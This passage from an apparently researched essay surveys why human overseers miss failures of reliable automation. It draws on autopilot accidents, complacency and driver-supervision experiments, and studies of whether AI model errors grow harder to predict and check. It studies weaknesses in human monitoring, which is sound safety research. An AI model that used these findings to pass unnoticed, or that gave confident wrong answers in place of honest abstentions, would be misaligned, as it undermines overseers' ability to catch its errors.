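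Sarter and Woods discuss the drawbacks of the alternatives too. Pilots can rate their own awareness, but people who have lost track of a situation often don't know it. Researchers can freeze the simulation and ask questions, but a question about the mode reminds the pilot that the mode matters. Sarter and Woods prefer to build events into the flight that an aware pilot would react to, as they did with the lost signal. That method relies on awareness showing in behaviour, so they also interview pilots afterwards about why they did or didn't respond.

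### How an autopilot can hide a growing fault

Mode confusion arises because the automation is complicated. A second kind of accident has more to do with how well the automation works. An autopilot corrects for a developing fault so smoothly that the flight seems normal until the fault exceeds what the autopilot can correct. Accidents of this kind are the closest match in aviation to the worry that competence hides failure.

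On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 was cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when its outer right engine lost power. The uneven thrust tended to swing and roll the aircraft to the right. Pilots would normally counter this with the rudder, but the autopilot could not use the rudder, so it kept the wings level by turning the control wheel to the left. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the crew left the autopilot on while they tried to restart the engine. The aircraft slowed, which made its controls less effective, until the autopilot could not correct any further. At about the time the captain disconnected it, the aircraft rolled over to the right and dived. It fell 31,500 feet before the crew regained control, and it was badly damaged, but everyone on board survived.

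The NTSB blamed the captain for concentrating on the engine and neglecting the flight instruments, and listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing cause. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, blames the lack of feedback. He treats the crew as unaware of the developing problem, which is only partly right, because they knew that the engine had lost power. They had missed how much the autopilot was compensating for the loss and how little more it could compensate.

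In a second incident that Norman describes, the crew was luckier. At 35,000 feet, the flight engineer noticed that the level in one fuel tank was falling although he was drawing fuel from another. The captain sent him to look at the wing from the cabin and meanwhile saw that the control wheel was turned to the right. When the pilots switched off the autopilot, the aircraft began to roll. Fuel pouring from one wing had left the aircraft about 2,000 pounds out of balance, and the autopilot had been quietly correcting for it.

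Any controller that cancels disturbances can hide a growing fault until it reaches its limit. Suppose a fault grows by one unit a minute and an autopilot can offset up to 10 units. The aircraft flies straight for ten minutes, so its path doesn't reveal the fault. Then it starts to turn, and a pilot who takes over has to supply 10 units of correction at once, which someone flying by hand would have built up gradually. An autopilot that can offset 20 units hides the fault for twice as long and leaves the pilot with twice as much to correct. But it can fully offset a fault that stops growing at 15 units, which would exceed the weaker autopilot's limit. Whether the stronger autopilot is safer overall depends on how many faults it fully offsets and how much harder the remaining ones are for a pilot to handle.

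In both incidents, the flight path no longer revealed the fault. These autopilots turned the same control wheel that the pilots used, so the wheel's position still showed the fault, but nobody was looking at it. Sarter and Woods warn that newer cockpits have reduced or removed some cues of this kind, such as moving throttles and noise.

Backup equipment can hide faults for much longer. Charette (2009), in *Automated to Death*, describes Malaysia Airlines Flight 124, a Boeing 777 that left Perth for Kuala Lumpur on 1 August 2005. One of its navigation units contained six accelerometers, which measure changes in motion, and could work with one broken. One had failed in 2001. Because the unit still worked, the rules didn't require the airline to replace it.

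A second accelerometer failed as the aircraft climbed past 36,571 feet. A software flaw then let the unit use readings from an accelerometer that had failed four years earlier. The aircraft suddenly pitched its nose up 18 degrees and climbed, and the crew got simultaneous warnings that they were flying too slowly and too fast. At 41,000 feet, the pilot disconnected the autopilot and lowered the nose. The autothrottle added power, and the aircraft dropped 4,000 feet. When the pilot pulled the throttles back, it climbed 2,000 feet before he had it under control. He returned to Perth, and nobody was hurt.

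The software flaw had gone unnoticed for a decade because the designers had never considered this combination of failures and so hadn't tested for it. The pilots had no usable cue before the second failure. The spare accelerometers had kept the unit working for four years, but they also removed the pressure to repair the first fault, which left the unit with less protection than people supposed.

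### Norman's comparison with a co-pilot

Norman argues against the idea that cockpits have too much automation. He asks the reader to imagine a captain who hands control to the autopilot, and another who hands it to the first officer, who flies by hand. From the captain's seat, both flights are automatic. But a first officer who had to keep turning the wheel further would probably say something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and the crew would start looking for the cause. The autopilot makes the same corrections without comment.

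A third accident in the essay involves no automation. In 1979, a commuter aircraft crashed while landing at Cape Cod. The first officer had said they were too low, but the captain, who was incapacitated and possibly already dead of a heart attack, didn't reply. His silence didn't alarm the first officer, whom he had recently hired, because he seldom replied and often flew low. To Norman, this shows that people can lose track of a flight when the person or machine in control gives no feedback.

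The Cape Cod case also weakens Norman's comparison between an autopilot and a talkative co-pilot, because it shows that a human colleague may be just as uninformative as an autopilot. Norman's co-pilot represents a well-trained crew performing well. In a United Airlines simulator study that Norman cites, captains pretended to be incapacitated during an approach. The other crew members took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to notice and correct the situation, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the simulated ground.

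Norman thinks that the automation of his time had an awkward, intermediate level of intelligence. It could take over most of the work but could neither handle every abnormal situation nor give sensible feedback on what it was doing, so he suggests making it either less intelligent or more so. If he is right, greater competence makes the overseer's job harder up to a point. Further progress could then make the job easier again, provided that designers use some of it to improve feedback. He admits that nobody yet knew how to do this well. Cockpits already had too many alarms, each triggered when one instrument crossed one threshold, and pilots found many of them unreliable. They would soon learn to ignore an autopilot that announced every correction.

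### Strong, silent and sometimes wrong

Woods and Sarter call automation "strong but sometimes silent" when it has a lot of authority to act and gives little feedback about what it does. They add that it can be difficult to direct when time is short. High authority and poor feedback are each manageable alone, because a silent device with little authority can't do much harm, and the crew has a chance to intervene when a powerful one makes its actions obvious.

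The combination is most dangerous when the machine acts on false data. In February 2009, a Turkish Airlines flight was approaching Amsterdam when one of its two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground, failed at 1,950 feet and gave a reading as if the aircraft were about to touch down. The automation cut engine power, as it should just before landing. Charette reports that the pilots reacted to the warnings too late, and nine people died.

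Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the nose down if a sensor indicated that it was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. On both flights that sensor failed, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down with more force than the pilots could easily counter. The crew of the first aircraft had never heard of MCAS because Boeing had left it out of their manuals and training.

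MCAS and the Turkish Airlines autothrottle both responded to their inputs as designed. Neither could check whether the aircraft was really in the situation the sensor indicated, so neither could warn the crew that the reading might be wrong. These accidents are strong evidence that authority without feedback is dangerous, but weaker evidence that competence hides failure. MCAS turned a minor fault into an emergency within minutes, whereas the autopilots had hidden the lost engine power and the leaking fuel by compensating for them.

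A ship's grounding is a better example of how a good record can make people less watchful. In June 1995, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* less than an hour after it left Bermuda for Boston. The GPS unit switched to estimating the ship's position without allowing for wind or currents, and the autopilot steered by those estimates for 34 hours until the ship ran aground near Nantucket. The officers were supposed to check the GPS position every hour against one from a separate radio system. The NTSB concluded that they had come to rely too much on the equipment, and its flawless performance until then had probably encouraged that reliance.

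### What accident records leave out

Accidents are a selected sample. Investigators study the flights on which the automation reached its limit and the crew failed to recover, but not the far more numerous flights on which the automation compensated for a gust or a weak engine, or the crew noticed something odd and dealt with it. Hindsight also makes the missed cue look more obvious than it was. Woods and Sarter describe a funnel in which simulator studies reveal many breakdowns between crews and automation, ordinary operations produce occasional, mostly harmless ones, and very few end in an accident.

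In the experiment with 418 mode changes, pilots failed to check about 14 changes per one-hour simulated flight. In 2000, the world's commercial jets had 20 fatal accidents in 18 million flights, or one per 900,000 flights, according to Boeing figures that Charette quotes. The comparison is rough, since simulated flights aren't a perfect guide to real ones, but missing an annunciator is clearly almost always harmless. Usually the pilot was expecting the change, or something else would have revealed a problem in time.

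Statistics on causes have a similar weakness. Sarter quotes a 1994 NTSB statement that inadequate monitoring lay behind more than 80% of accidents. If an aircraft crashes after giving any sign of trouble, someone can nearly always say in hindsight that the crew should have caught it. The figure doesn't show how often crews monitor just as poorly and land safely, or whether they monitored better with less automation.

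Norman observes that the accident rate fell as high-technology controls came in, and that people usually credit the controls. Training, engines and air traffic control improved over the same decades, so the decline doesn't measure the effect of automation alone. Still, the decline makes it unlikely that automation has caused more accidents than it has prevented. The accidents in this section are better read as part of the downside of a large improvement, and better feedback might have prevented some of them.

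The records can't show whether crews catch a smaller share of failures as automation gets more reliable. Accident numbers could fall because the equipment fails less often, because crews catch more of its failures, or because crews catch a smaller share but the equipment has improved enough to make up for it. To tell these apart, researchers would have to count the failures that crews caught as well as those they missed. Voluntary reports, such as the one about the fuel leak, record some of the failures that crews caught, but nobody knows what fraction.

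## Experiments on monitoring reliable automation

Experiments can supply a count that accident records lack, of how often people notice when automation fails, because researchers decide when the failures happen and can see who notices. Many of these experiments test warnings that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published in the early 1980s.

### Bainbridge's ironies as predictions

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial plants where an operator watches an automatic controller and takes over when something goes wrong. Designers who think people are unreliable automate every task they can and leave the rest to those same people. Bainbridge expected operators to struggle with these tasks. Manual skill fades without practice, yet operators usually have to take over in abnormal conditions, which call for more skill than usual. Even highly motivated people can't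 keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens on a display. Operators also won't monitor a controller effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time.

One of Bainbridge's ironies is that a company installs a controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. If the controller uses more information than a person can take in, and uses it faster, the operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge recommended alarms for rare events and wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously". She thought that making a computer fail more often just to keep operators alert would be a mistake, because they would stop trusting it.

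*Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) restates a broader prediction that Endsley published in 2017 as the automation conundrum. The more automation a system has, and the more reliable and robust that automation is, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. This prediction concerns how well people handle a failure when one occurs, so by the formula for undetected errors, it could be true of a system that still lets fewer errors through than its predecessor did. The conundrum also combines how much of the work a machine does with how reliably it does it, which experiments usually vary separately.

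### A computer that watches the gauges

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had 24 adults operate a simple flight simulation. They used a joystick to keep a target centred and pumped fuel between tanks, while a computer monitored four gauges. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a pointer shifted away from its normal position. Usually the computer turned on a red light and corrected the fault. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. The researchers told participants to concentrate on the joystick and fuel tasks, but warned them that the computer was imperfect and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

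For one group, the computer's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of every 16 faults for half of the group and 9 of every 16 for the other half. For another group, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. On average, both groups had a computer that caught about 72% of faults. After the first 40 minutes, people with the alternating computer were catching more than 80% of the faults it missed, while people with the constant computer were still catching few. In the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched off the automated monitoring. The constant group improved but never caught up with the alternating group.

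Parasuraman and colleagues attribute the difference to complacency. Both groups had the same instructions and did equally well on the joystick and fuel tasks, so the alternating group wasn't neglecting its other work to watch the gauges. The result complicates Bainbridge's warning about artificial failures, because a machine that was sometimes less reliable kept people alert, at least for the two hours the experiment lasted.

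It is much weaker evidence that higher reliability makes people worse monitors. To their surprise, Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference within the constant group between people whose computer caught 14 faults in 16 and people whose computer caught 9. With so few participants, they could easily have missed a moderate difference. But if both halves did catch the same share of the faults their computer missed, three and a half times as many faults went undetected with the less reliable computer, because it left seven for the person to find in every ten minutes instead of two. In 1993, May and colleagues did find that people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the monitoring by hand.

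Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, report two experiments with 40 people, probably including the one above. After about 20 minutes, people were again much worse at detecting failures when the automation's reliability was constant than when it varied. But when monitoring the gauges was their only task, they caught failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied. Complacency in this task therefore depended on competition for attention. Someone who also has to operate a joystick has a good reason to look away from gauges that rarely require action, and less reason if the computer was unreliable ten minutes ago.

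Bainbridge's claim about the half-hour limit concerns displays on which very little happens. These gauges needed attention several times in every half-hour session, so the good performance of people who only watched doesn't refute her claim.

### When the failure comes once

An autopilot that missed two faults every ten minutes would never enter service, so researchers who want to study more realistic reliability have to make failures so rare that each participant may see only one. Molloy and Parasuraman did this in 1996, and later writers cite their work as evidence of a first-failure effect, in which people respond very poorly when automation that has worked perfectly for a while fails for the first time.

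*Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) reports two studies in which people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. In part of the work, a single failure occurred over three sessions. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring. As reliability rose, people trusted the system more and monitored it less well. They also did worse on displays that were harder to interpret. These results support the conundrum more directly than the gauge experiments do, because here reliability itself affected monitoring.

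Monitoring also got worse with experience, so overseers may not learn a system's failure boundary by using it. Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, a dissertation that seems to describe the same two studies, adds that people who said they trusted automation more and used it more often were poorer monitors overall.

In *System Reliability, Trust, and Complacency in Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring*, participants responded to automated alerts about simulated traces of a baby's heartbeat. The system's reliability was low for one group and high for another, and it made only one error for a third. No one in the third group rejected the wrong alert.

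Showing each participant only one failure is realistic, but it yields little data, because each person contributes a single hit or miss and is no longer naive afterward. The experiments therefore measure the response to a first failure, which may be much worse than the response to a fifth. The first response is the one that matters for a system that fails once in an operator's career, but probably not for an AI model that makes a mistake every week.

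### Noticing that a good system has got worse

Overseers may also need to notice a gradual decline in a tool's reliability, such as after an update or when it starts to receive unfamiliar cases. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 60 people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid. In training, the aid was right either 75% or 90% of the time. Over the next 100 screens, its reliability stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points, with no announcement. Participants checked every verdict and pressed a "Failure" button if they thought the aid had got worse.

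By the end, the 75% aid had to lose 2.5 points before people had an even chance of reporting a decline, and the 90% aid had to lose 4.6. That looks like another case of reliability dulling people's judgement. But the model that Tan and colleagues fitted also gives the chance that a typical participant had pressed the button when nothing had changed:

| Actual fall in reliability | Reported a decline, 75% aid | Reported a decline, 90% aid |
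|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

People with the better aid were slower to complain, but they also raised far fewer false alarms and were better at telling a real decline from no decline. This makes sense because errors are easier to notice when they are rare, and a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% increases the number of errors by half, whereas a fall from 75% to 70% increases it by only a fifth.

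So high reliability can help an overseer who keeps checking everything. These participants had to verify each verdict, and the researchers had told them to watch for a decline, which removed most of the opportunity for complacency. Even the better aid was wrong at least once in ten screens, so it produced many more errors to count than an aid that errs once in 1,000 screens would.

### Drivers who looked at the obstacle and hit it

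*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) found that watching closely isn't always enough. On a Swedish test track, 106 Volvo Cars employees supervised a car that drove itself almost flawlessly for 30 minutes behind another vehicle, mostly at 70 km/h. The vehicle in front then swerved to reveal an obstacle about three seconds ahead, either an inflatable model of a stationary car or a full garbage bag. The obstacle had also been briefly visible from a bend 14 seconds before the car reached it.

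The researchers told 30 of the drivers little more than to supervise the car, and gave them no reminders. Eleven of these drivers looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a stretch, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. For this group, the researchers had programmed the car to brake by itself. Six drivers steered around the obstacle, but only one of them did so before the car braked.

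For the other 76 drivers, the car didn't brake. These drivers had clearer instructions and received a reminder whenever they looked away too long. Sixty of them also had training on the car's limits, which included a scenario where it failed to detect an obstacle and the driver had to brake or steer. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road, but 21 of the 76 still hit the obstacle. Reminders to keep their hands on the wheel didn't help either. Of the 30 trained drivers who also got these, 9 crashed, compared with 7 of the 30 trained drivers who got only attention reminders.

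When Victor and colleagues asked the drivers who crashed why they had done so, most said that they had expected the car to deal with the obstacle or had realised too late that it wouldn't. They rated their trust in the car at 6.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, against 3.8 for those who avoided the obstacle. One explained, "Because the car had acted error-free during the drive thus far." The drivers gave these ratings after the event, so those who crashed may well have cited trust as an excuse. Their explanation is still plausible, because half an hour of smooth driving is more vivid than a slide about sensor limits seen a week earlier.

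Some trained drivers were still inattentive. Of those who crashed, 38% glanced away from the road in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who didn't. But in about 15 of the 21 crashes, the driver's eyes were on the road for those entire five seconds. About half the drivers who crashed said they hadn't noticed the obstacle until the vehicle in front swerved, although their eyes had been on the road when it first came into view. Some may have looked without seeing it. The rest had the obvious cue in front of them and misjudged how the car would respond.

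A visible failure earlier in the drive didn't prevent this. For sixteen of the drivers, the car had drifted into the next lane 15 minutes before the obstacle. Six of the 16 did nothing about the drift, and five later hit the bag. Perhaps they had regained their trust by then, or perhaps they learned nothing from a steering problem about how the car handled obstacles.

The experiments couldn't test whether better automation makes people worse supervisors, though these crashes are often cited as proof that it does. Every driver had the same near-perfect car, so there was no less reliable car to compare it with. Nobody drove the route by hand either, so it's unknown how many people would have hit a garbage bag that appeared three seconds ahead in ordinary driving. Some drivers also pointed out that this was a controlled test and that hitting the target probably wouldn't have been dangerous.

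A simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, does compare automated with manual driving. Level 2 means the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. Most drivers anticipated the hazards when driving manually, but under automation they started to respond later, with less time left before a collision. Other test-track experiments suggest that a clear request to take over can solve much of the problem. When an automated car issued one before its drivers reached the same kind of obstacle, none of them crashed. However, the car can issue a request only if it detects that it needs help.

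Without such a request, it would be useful to know which drivers are likely to do nothing. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) used data from 54 of the test-track drivers to develop an algorithm to predict this, and identified three relevant patterns in their behaviour before the obstacle appeared. Asking drivers how aware they are is less promising. Endsley cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies that found very little correlation between how aware people were and how aware they thought they were. In a study of Tesla drivers, 46% believed that Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45% reported more complacency. Both could be true at different moments, since a driver who doesn't have to steer can look around more or stop paying attention.

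### Does the effect hold for professionals?

Most participants in the laboratory studies had no professional experience of the task, and the tasks were simple. Researchers have long argued, rather heatedly, about whether the results apply to trained crews with complicated equipment.

In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 studies that varied the degree of automation, meaning how much of a task the machine takes over. A machine that highlights relevant data has a low degree of automation, and one that chooses an action and carries it out has a high degree. With more automation, people did better in routine operation and had less work to do, but they knew less about what was going on and performed worse when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller the tree, the harder it falls.

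The lumberjack effect supports only the part of Endsley's conundrum that concerns the degree of automation, meaning how much of a task the machine does, and not the part that concerns reliability. The two can change separately. A coding assistant that starts to run its own commands has a higher degree of automation, even if it is no more reliable. If it writes better code but a person still runs every command, only its reliability has changed.

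Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the effect on expert operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. Eight teams of three worked with an aid that automated a checklist to four different degrees, and dealt with a valve stuck open. The researchers did not find the predicted trade-off. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they ask why design advice should rest on a model with such questionable predictive value.

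Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues reply in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the simulator study couldn't have settled the matter. They say that eight teams were too few, that the questionnaire measuring operators' awareness had never been validated, and that Jamieson and Skraaning had played down the operators' negative ratings of the highest degree of automation. They also argue that the valve had failed, not the automation.

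Endsley agrees with most of this, but thinks the stuck valve was a fair test because many real automation failures look like that. Her own objections are stronger. Each team faced a stuck valve four times, so they can hardly have been surprised after the first. They also had no competing task, which may be why the nuclear crews did well, since people without one weren't complacent in the 1993 gauge experiment either.

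Small samples are a problem for both sides. In 2005, Metzger and Parasuraman tested 20 air traffic controllers with an aid that warned them of aircraft on conflicting paths. The controllers did better with the aid when it worked. When it was unreliable, they tended to do worse than by hand, but a difference of that size would turn up by chance about one time in seven. The result is weak evidence either way, though Endsley counts the trend as support for the lumberjack effect and Jamieson and Skraaning count its lack of statistical significance against it.

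Endsley also cites 26 aviation accidents and incidents involving automation as evidence that experienced crews lose track of it. Crews do lose track, but a list of accidents can't show whether they do so more often as the degree of automation rises. The meta-analysis shows that a trade-off occurs in the kinds of tasks researchers usually study, but by its own account it included few professionals in realistic settings. The size of the effect for such people remains unknown, and the study of nuclear crews is too small to show that there is none.

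Skraaning and Jamieson have since questioned what experimenters mean by "automation failure". After examining several airline accidents, they sorted failures into 13 categories, which include faulty program logic, bad sensor data, conflicts between automated systems and operator mistakes. Their criticism fits the 737 MAX crashes, in which software acted as designed on a false reading. Experiments in which a computer simply misses a fault on a gauge are a poor model of such failures. Endsley correctly objects that nobody has shown that people respond differently to the various kinds of failure, but experimenters have rarely compared them.

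### What scripted failures leave out

In the gauge experiment, the researchers chose when each fault would occur and which ones the computer would miss. They spread the faults evenly over the four gauges and scheduled them at unpredictable intervals, so participants had no pattern to learn. A pointer moved just as visibly when the computer was reliable as when it wasn't. Reliability could therefore affect detection through attention and expectation, but not by making individual failures harder to see.

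Deleting failures at random is a sensible way to isolate complacency, but real systems don't improve that way. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether gains in capability weaken cues. The test-track study has the same gap, since the obstacle was equally visible to drivers who trusted the car and drivers who didn't.

Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson came closer to this question in 2006 by looking at which tasks an automated aid failed on. Failures on tasks that people could easily do themselves undermined their trust in the aid. People may respond too strongly to this cue if the aid is good at harder tasks. If an aid stopped making such mistakes, people would lose the cue and probably trust the aid more, even if it still failed just as often on hard tasks, where they are least able to check it.

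A direct test would keep the error rate and workload the same and vary only how easily people could tell failures from successes. If people caught fewer errors when failures looked more like successes, complacency about a good record couldn't explain the difference, because the record would be equally good in both cases. Researchers would still need to find out whether more capable systems fail in less recognisable ways, which they can't learn from failures they scripted themselves.

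## Tests of AI models: are errors becoming less predictable?

Researchers can test whether more capable systems fail in less recognisable ways by giving weaker and stronger models the same tasks and comparing which ones they get wrong. Zhou and colleagues did this in 2024 with 32 language models released between 2020 and 2023: ten of OpenAI's GPT models, ten of Meta's LLaMA models, and twelve BLOOM models from the open research project BigScience. These models are long obsolete, and the results are now historical. The study examined difficulty, abstention and human checking together, while the later studies described below each cover only part of this.

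Some of the 32 models had only learned to continue a text. Developers had trained the others further to follow instructions, often with human feedback. Each model added numbers of up to 100 digits, unscrambled anagrams of 3 to 20 letters, and named the largest city within a given distance of another city. It also answered science questions from school to graduate level and reworked information, for example by sorting a patient's drugs alphabetically. The researchers asked every question in 15 natural wordings and scored the roughly 4.2 million answers automatically.

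Zhou and colleagues put difficulty on a human scale by recruiting people online, mostly non-experts, and recording how hard they expected questions to be and how hard they found them. For most tasks, the researchers picked a feature that tracked those expectations, such as the number of carries in a sum or letters in an anagram, and converted it into the percentage of people expected to fail. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scored 35, and unscrambling "ngiotuq" scored 50.

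The researchers sorted answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. The avoidant group includes abstentions such as "I can't do that" and rambling text that clearly isn't an answer.

### Errors on easy questions persisted

Models answered correctly more often as they grew and got better at following instructions. They did worse on questions that humans find harder, so people were right to be warier of those questions. The main exception was the BLOOM models' performance on addition.

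Overseers would have been wrong to stop checking answers to easy questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy, even at the lowest difficulty level. The only safe region Zhou and colleagues point to was science questions up to medium difficulty, which GPT-4 answered almost perfectly.

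How difficult humans find a question can predict a model's success on average without showing where people can stop checking its answers. The study's measure of difficulty concordance scores how closely a model's success resembles a sharp step, so a model that solves every question up to a certain difficulty and none beyond it gets a perfect score. If another model's success rate falls gradually from 80% on the easiest questions to 20% on the hardest, difficulty is still a useful cue, but the model's answers need checking at every level.

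On this measure, the instruction-trained models scored lower than the raw ones. Part of the raw models' advantage may be trivial, since a model that fails at nearly everything has a boundary that is easy to learn. The study therefore supports the modest conclusion that difficulty became a weaker predictor of errors but remained useful.

### Wrong answers replaced non-answers

Abstention changed more. Avoidant answers almost disappeared with GPT-4, and incorrect answers replaced many of them. For example, a hypothetical model might get 20 of 100 questions right, get 20 wrong and avoid 60, while its successor gets 60 right, gets 35 wrong and avoids 5. Total failures fall from 80 to 40, but wrong answers that a user might believe rise from 20 to 35, so undetected errors can increase even though accuracy has improved.

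The avoidance that users lost was a rather poor warning, though. Much of the raw models' avoidance was unusable text, and avoidance generally did not increase with difficulty. Instruction-trained models improved on this by giving more responses that explicitly admitted a lack of knowledge, but these were too rare to make up for the overall fall in avoidance.

LLaMA and BLOOM include pairs of models that differ only in their later training, so Zhou and colleagues could separate its effect from that of size. The instruction-trained versions avoided far fewer questions and got far more wrong. Among responses that weren't correct, larger models also gave a higher proportion of wrong answers rather than non-answers. The researchers suspect that developers had penalised hedged answers and favoured difficult training material over simple examples. If so, the pattern reflects developers' aims, and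 they could change it.

By contrast, instruction-trained models were less likely to change from a right answer to a wrong one when a user rephrased a question, although some variation remained at every level of difficulty.

### What the second human study found

In a second study, participants marked models' answers as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. Zhou and colleagues looked for ranges of difficulty in which people rarely accepted a wrong answer. They found one for easy additions and a wider one for anagrams, which are simple to check by comparing letters, but very few elsewhere. People often accepted wrong answers even to questions they could tell were hard.

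These results show that non-experts were poor at checking the models of that time. They don't show whether people caught a smaller share of errors as models improved, because the published analysis breaks the mistakes down by difficulty, not by model generation.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later posted examples from models released after the main study. OpenAI's o1-preview unscrambled "electroluminescence" but turned the letters of "yummy" into "mummy". The smaller o1-mini spent more than 100 seconds on a very hard task and then gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. The researchers picked these examples by hand, so they don't show how often such failures occur.

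### Is human difficulty still a guide?

In the most recent test, an exam of elementary questions by Kelly and colleagues, models did worse on the types of question that people found easier. People were least accurate on mathematics and symbol manipulation (76%) and most accurate on questions about images (84%). The 18 models showed the reverse order, with 98% on mathematics and symbol manipulation and 83% on images. Models also did no better on questions that all four human testers had solved than on those that only three had solved.

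This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the exam includes only questions that at least one model had failed. Human difficulty could be a good guide to model errors across everything people ask and still be misleading for the questions selected this way.

Studies that didn't select questions in this way give a more mixed picture:

- *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared people and models on 160 puzzles about finding the best explanation for some facts. Their accuracy was correlated at 0.67. Where at least three quarters of the models failed, only 49% of people succeeded, against 85% where at least three quarters of the models were right.
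- *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) used deliberately confusing computer code. Four small reasoning models tended to fail where people did, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.47. Models without reasoning training showed no significant correlation.
- *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) found partial agreement on word puzzles, with striking exceptions. About 83% of people found the word "loll", which models missed 98% of the time.

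So how hard people find a question seems to be a reasonable guide to models' reasoning errors, but a poor guide to their errors in reading images or handling letters. Users can learn that distinction, but to apply it they have to recognize which kind of task a question involves. Finding "loll" looks like a vocabulary question, and the models plainly had the vocabulary, but it also requires handling letters.

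These comparisons don't show whether the cue fades as models improve. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) comes closer by examining wrong answers to puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few coloured grids. On 56 puzzles that people and every model sometimes failed, statistical classifiers had more trouble telling human errors from stronger models' errors than from weaker models' errors. Human-like mistakes are easier for an overseer to anticipate, but the overseer is also likely to make them while checking.

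Failures can be predictable even if they don't follow a single scale of difficulty. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates each question on 18 demands and uses the ratings to predict whether a model will succeed, including on unfamiliar kinds of task. Few people could apply 18 scales in their head, so an overseer would need software to make these predictions.

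### Task length as a cue

The time a task would take a person is another obvious sign of difficulty. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, asked experienced workers to rate how 41 models did on more than 6,000 kinds of text-based work. On average, 60% of the results were usable without edits. At that level, the chance of success is only about 6.6 percentage points lower for a task that takes a person ten times as long. In roughly half of the occupational groups, length made no statistically detectable difference.

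Length is thus a weak cue for everyday work, but it did not get weaker. Performance fell with length almost equally steeply for leading models from 2023–24 and from 2025, though the 2025 models did better at every length. The decline was steeper for larger models than for smaller ones, so length was a slightly more informative cue for them. This is the best direct evidence against a general loss of cues, at least up to 2025. However, the workers may have overlooked flaws in long documents, which would make length seem less important than it is.

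On software and research tasks, success declines much more steeply with length. METR, a non-profit evaluator, summarises this decline as a time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which a model succeeds half the time. Models can still fail often on tasks shorter than the horizon, so it isn't a safe limit. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimated that leading models of the time had a horizon of about two hours but reached 80% success only on tasks of about 40 minutes. On tasks between those lengths, an overseer would have to expect a failure rate of 20% to 50%.

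Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that such curves can't establish that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets deeper into a task. Some analysts have drawn this conclusion from them, and if it were true, overseers could relax towards the end. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 50% risk of failure in every hour of work, and the other half carry none. The agent will then succeed on 75% of one-hour tasks, 62.5% of two-hour tasks and about 56% of three-hour tasks. The risk within each task never changes, but the losses get smaller with each extra hour because an agent that has got that far is more likely to be on a risk-free task.

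The argument also assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of this assumption on two open reasoning models. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, which were the same in the short and long versions. Longer lists in the prompt caused much of the drop. An overseer who has seen a model do a short task reliably therefore can't count on it to do the same task reliably as part of a longer one.

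### How consistently agents succeed

Rabanser and colleagues ran the broadest tests of agents, which use tools and take many steps. They tested 15 models from early 2024 to mid-2026, ending with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. They ran each task five times under identical conditions. They also tried five paraphrases of the instructions, made tools fail at random and changed the format of the data.

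Their outcome consistency score for a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. This equals 1 minus the ratio of the results' variance, *p*(1 − *p*), to its maximum of 0.25. If an agent handles the same refund request correctly in three runs out of five, *p* is 0.6 and the score is 0.04. With four correct runs, the score is 0.36. The agent's overall score is the average across tasks.

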